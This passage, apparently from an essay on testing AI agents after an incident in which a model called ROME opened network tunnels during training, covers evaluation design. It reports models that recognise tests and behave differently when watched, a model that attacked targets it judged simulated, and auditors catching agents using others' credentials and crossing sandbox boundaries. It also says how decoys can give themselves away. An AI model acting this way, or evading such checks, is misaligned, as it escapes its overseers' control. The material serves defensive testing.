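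Some users also fine-tune the model they download for their own work, and others run a quantised copy, as ROME's users can. Either change can alter the model's behaviour. A developer can't test every variant, but it can follow the approach of Wallace and colleagues and produce a few likely ones to test. For ROME, these might be a quantised copy, a copy fine-tuned on ordinary office work, and a copy deliberately trained to remove the caution the team added after the incident. If the tunnelling came back in the last copy, users would know that the fix was shallow.

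An agent's tools are at least as important, because an agent that reads email and websites meets more strangers' instructions than one that only edits files. In Gray Swan's tracker, hidden instructions compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks in 2.3% of cases, compared with 94.3% for an open-weight Nvidia model, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. People who host an open-weight model themselves can also bypass its safeguards, as CAISI pointed out in its assessment of GLM-5.2. A developer that tests ROME only with its own software, which can intercept destructive commands, is testing a safer setup than many users will have.

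### Models that recognise a test

An agent that knows it is being tested may behave differently from one that thinks it has a real job. UK AISI found signs of this before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, when the model considered in 96% of runs whether it was in an evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports this figure and warns that several of the properties that make agents easy to oversee are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

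Models can behave worse in a test than in real use, although the more obvious fear is that they will behave better. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, and carefully compared the results with similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reported that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs, but in only 5% to 24% of real ones.

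The results seem to have depended on how the model interpreted the test's purpose. When it correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, it respected them 61.3% of the time. Some models took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, treated the warning as a trick, and respected it only 22.8% of the time. The researchers matched tests to real cases only roughly, and six models are a small sample. Still, a developer can't simply assume that its tests make the model look better than it is.

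In the same study, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so testing is still useful for ranking models even though the scores were inaccurate. It is therefore suited to comparing ROME with the version of the model from before RL. If both recognise the test about equally often, some of the distortion should cancel out, and the difference between their scores would still be informative.

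Evaluators also have to decide how to treat misbehaviour when the agent reasons that nothing is real. After AISI's incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation. The agent, Claude Mythos 5, often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even if the model believes it is in a simulation. That seems right, because an agent that mistakes a real server for a test can do as much damage as one that doesn't care about causing harm.

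ROME is much smaller than the models in these studies, and OpenAI reports that each generation of models is better at detecting tests. Tests may therefore reflect ROME's normal behavior more accurately. Its incident also happened during training, where every task was artificial.

### What a developer can test without any incident report

A developer that has never heard of ROME can still look for unrequested actions. It should start with the training records, since they are the largest sample of the agent's behavior that the developer will ever have. Searching them for outgoing connections, new background programs and unexplained GPU use takes little compute compared with new runs.

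New tests can then cover what training did not. The studies above suggest how to design them:

- Put decoys within reach, such as a server that accepts tunnels, an idle GPU and a fake password, and log every attempt to use them. The agent's attempts then appear to succeed, and nothing leaves the building.
- Use many different tasks a few times each, including some that the agent can't complete, and give it a working way to stop and ask for help.
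- Run at least some tests at the highest reasoning effort and with long step limits.
- Run the same tests on the version from before RL.
- Repeat a sample with the tools, network access and modified weights that users are likely to have.

Decoys solve part of the conflict between safety and measurement because they let a developer observe attempts that a tight sandbox would hide, without endangering other people as an open one would. But a capable model may notice that a server is fake, and OpenAI warns that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can reveal that the setting is artificial even when the task comes from real use.

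Fixed tests find the failures that their designers anticipated. OpenAI therefore also uses auditor agents, which change the task and surroundings, watch the response and adapt their next attempt, much as Xiaomi's hack agent did with its training environments. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and trying to cross a sandbox boundary to recover lost data. Using an auditor is better than waiting for rare behaviour to appear, because it can search for the one task in 1,000 that triggers it. However, the rule of three no longer applies. An auditor that succeeds on its four-hundredth try has shown that the behaviour is possible, but its success rate can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users would see it.

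A small team could add the incidents that ROGUE-AI has already rebuilt to its own tests, which would save it most of the design work. The team still couldn't rule out very rare events. At an assumed one dollar per run, 30,000 runs would cost $30,000, not including pay for people to read the results.

### What a detailed report would add

An incident report that gives the task and the rate of the behaviour greatly reduces the number of runs a tester needs. Suppose the ROME team had reported that the tunnel appeared in 5% of attempts at one kind of task, such as auditing a server. By the rule of three, about 60 runs without a tunnel on new tasks of that kind would exclude a 5% rate in the released model. If the earlier checkpoint still opened tunnels at the reported rate in the same test, the difference would also be evidence that the retraining had worked. Without the task and the rate, a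 tester needs 30,000 runs or more to exclude rare behaviour, and can't be sure that any of them puts the agent in a situation that would trigger it.

Bouke proposes a list of facts for every incident report: whether the agent could have completed its task within the rules, whether it could stop and tried to, what let the action through, how many agents took part and whether they shared a channel, and the dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure. The first four affect how to design a test. If the task was impossible, the tester should include impossible tasks. If the agent had no way to stop, the tester can add one and see whether it still opens tunnels. The network rules that let the action through indicate how to set up the sandbox, and if the agents shared a channel, the tester should test many together. The ROME report makes clear that an outgoing connection got through, but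 it doesn't explain why the environment allowed it or give any of the other facts.

Bouke's list would be more useful to testers if it included the number of blocked attempts. If the firewall stopped 500 connections and missed one, a tester could expect to see attempts within a manageable number of runs. If the agent tried once and succeeded, the tester's money would be better spent on searching the training records.

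Publishing the exact scenario is risky because once a developer trains a model on it, a clean result may show only that the model has learned that scenario. The ROME team intended its new safety data for both training and evaluation, so it would need to keep some scenarios out of training and preferably have someone else write those.

A detailed report might also show that the cause was an infected package or an intruder. Testing ROME's released weights would then be the wrong response, because clean runs would not remove the package or keep the intruder out.
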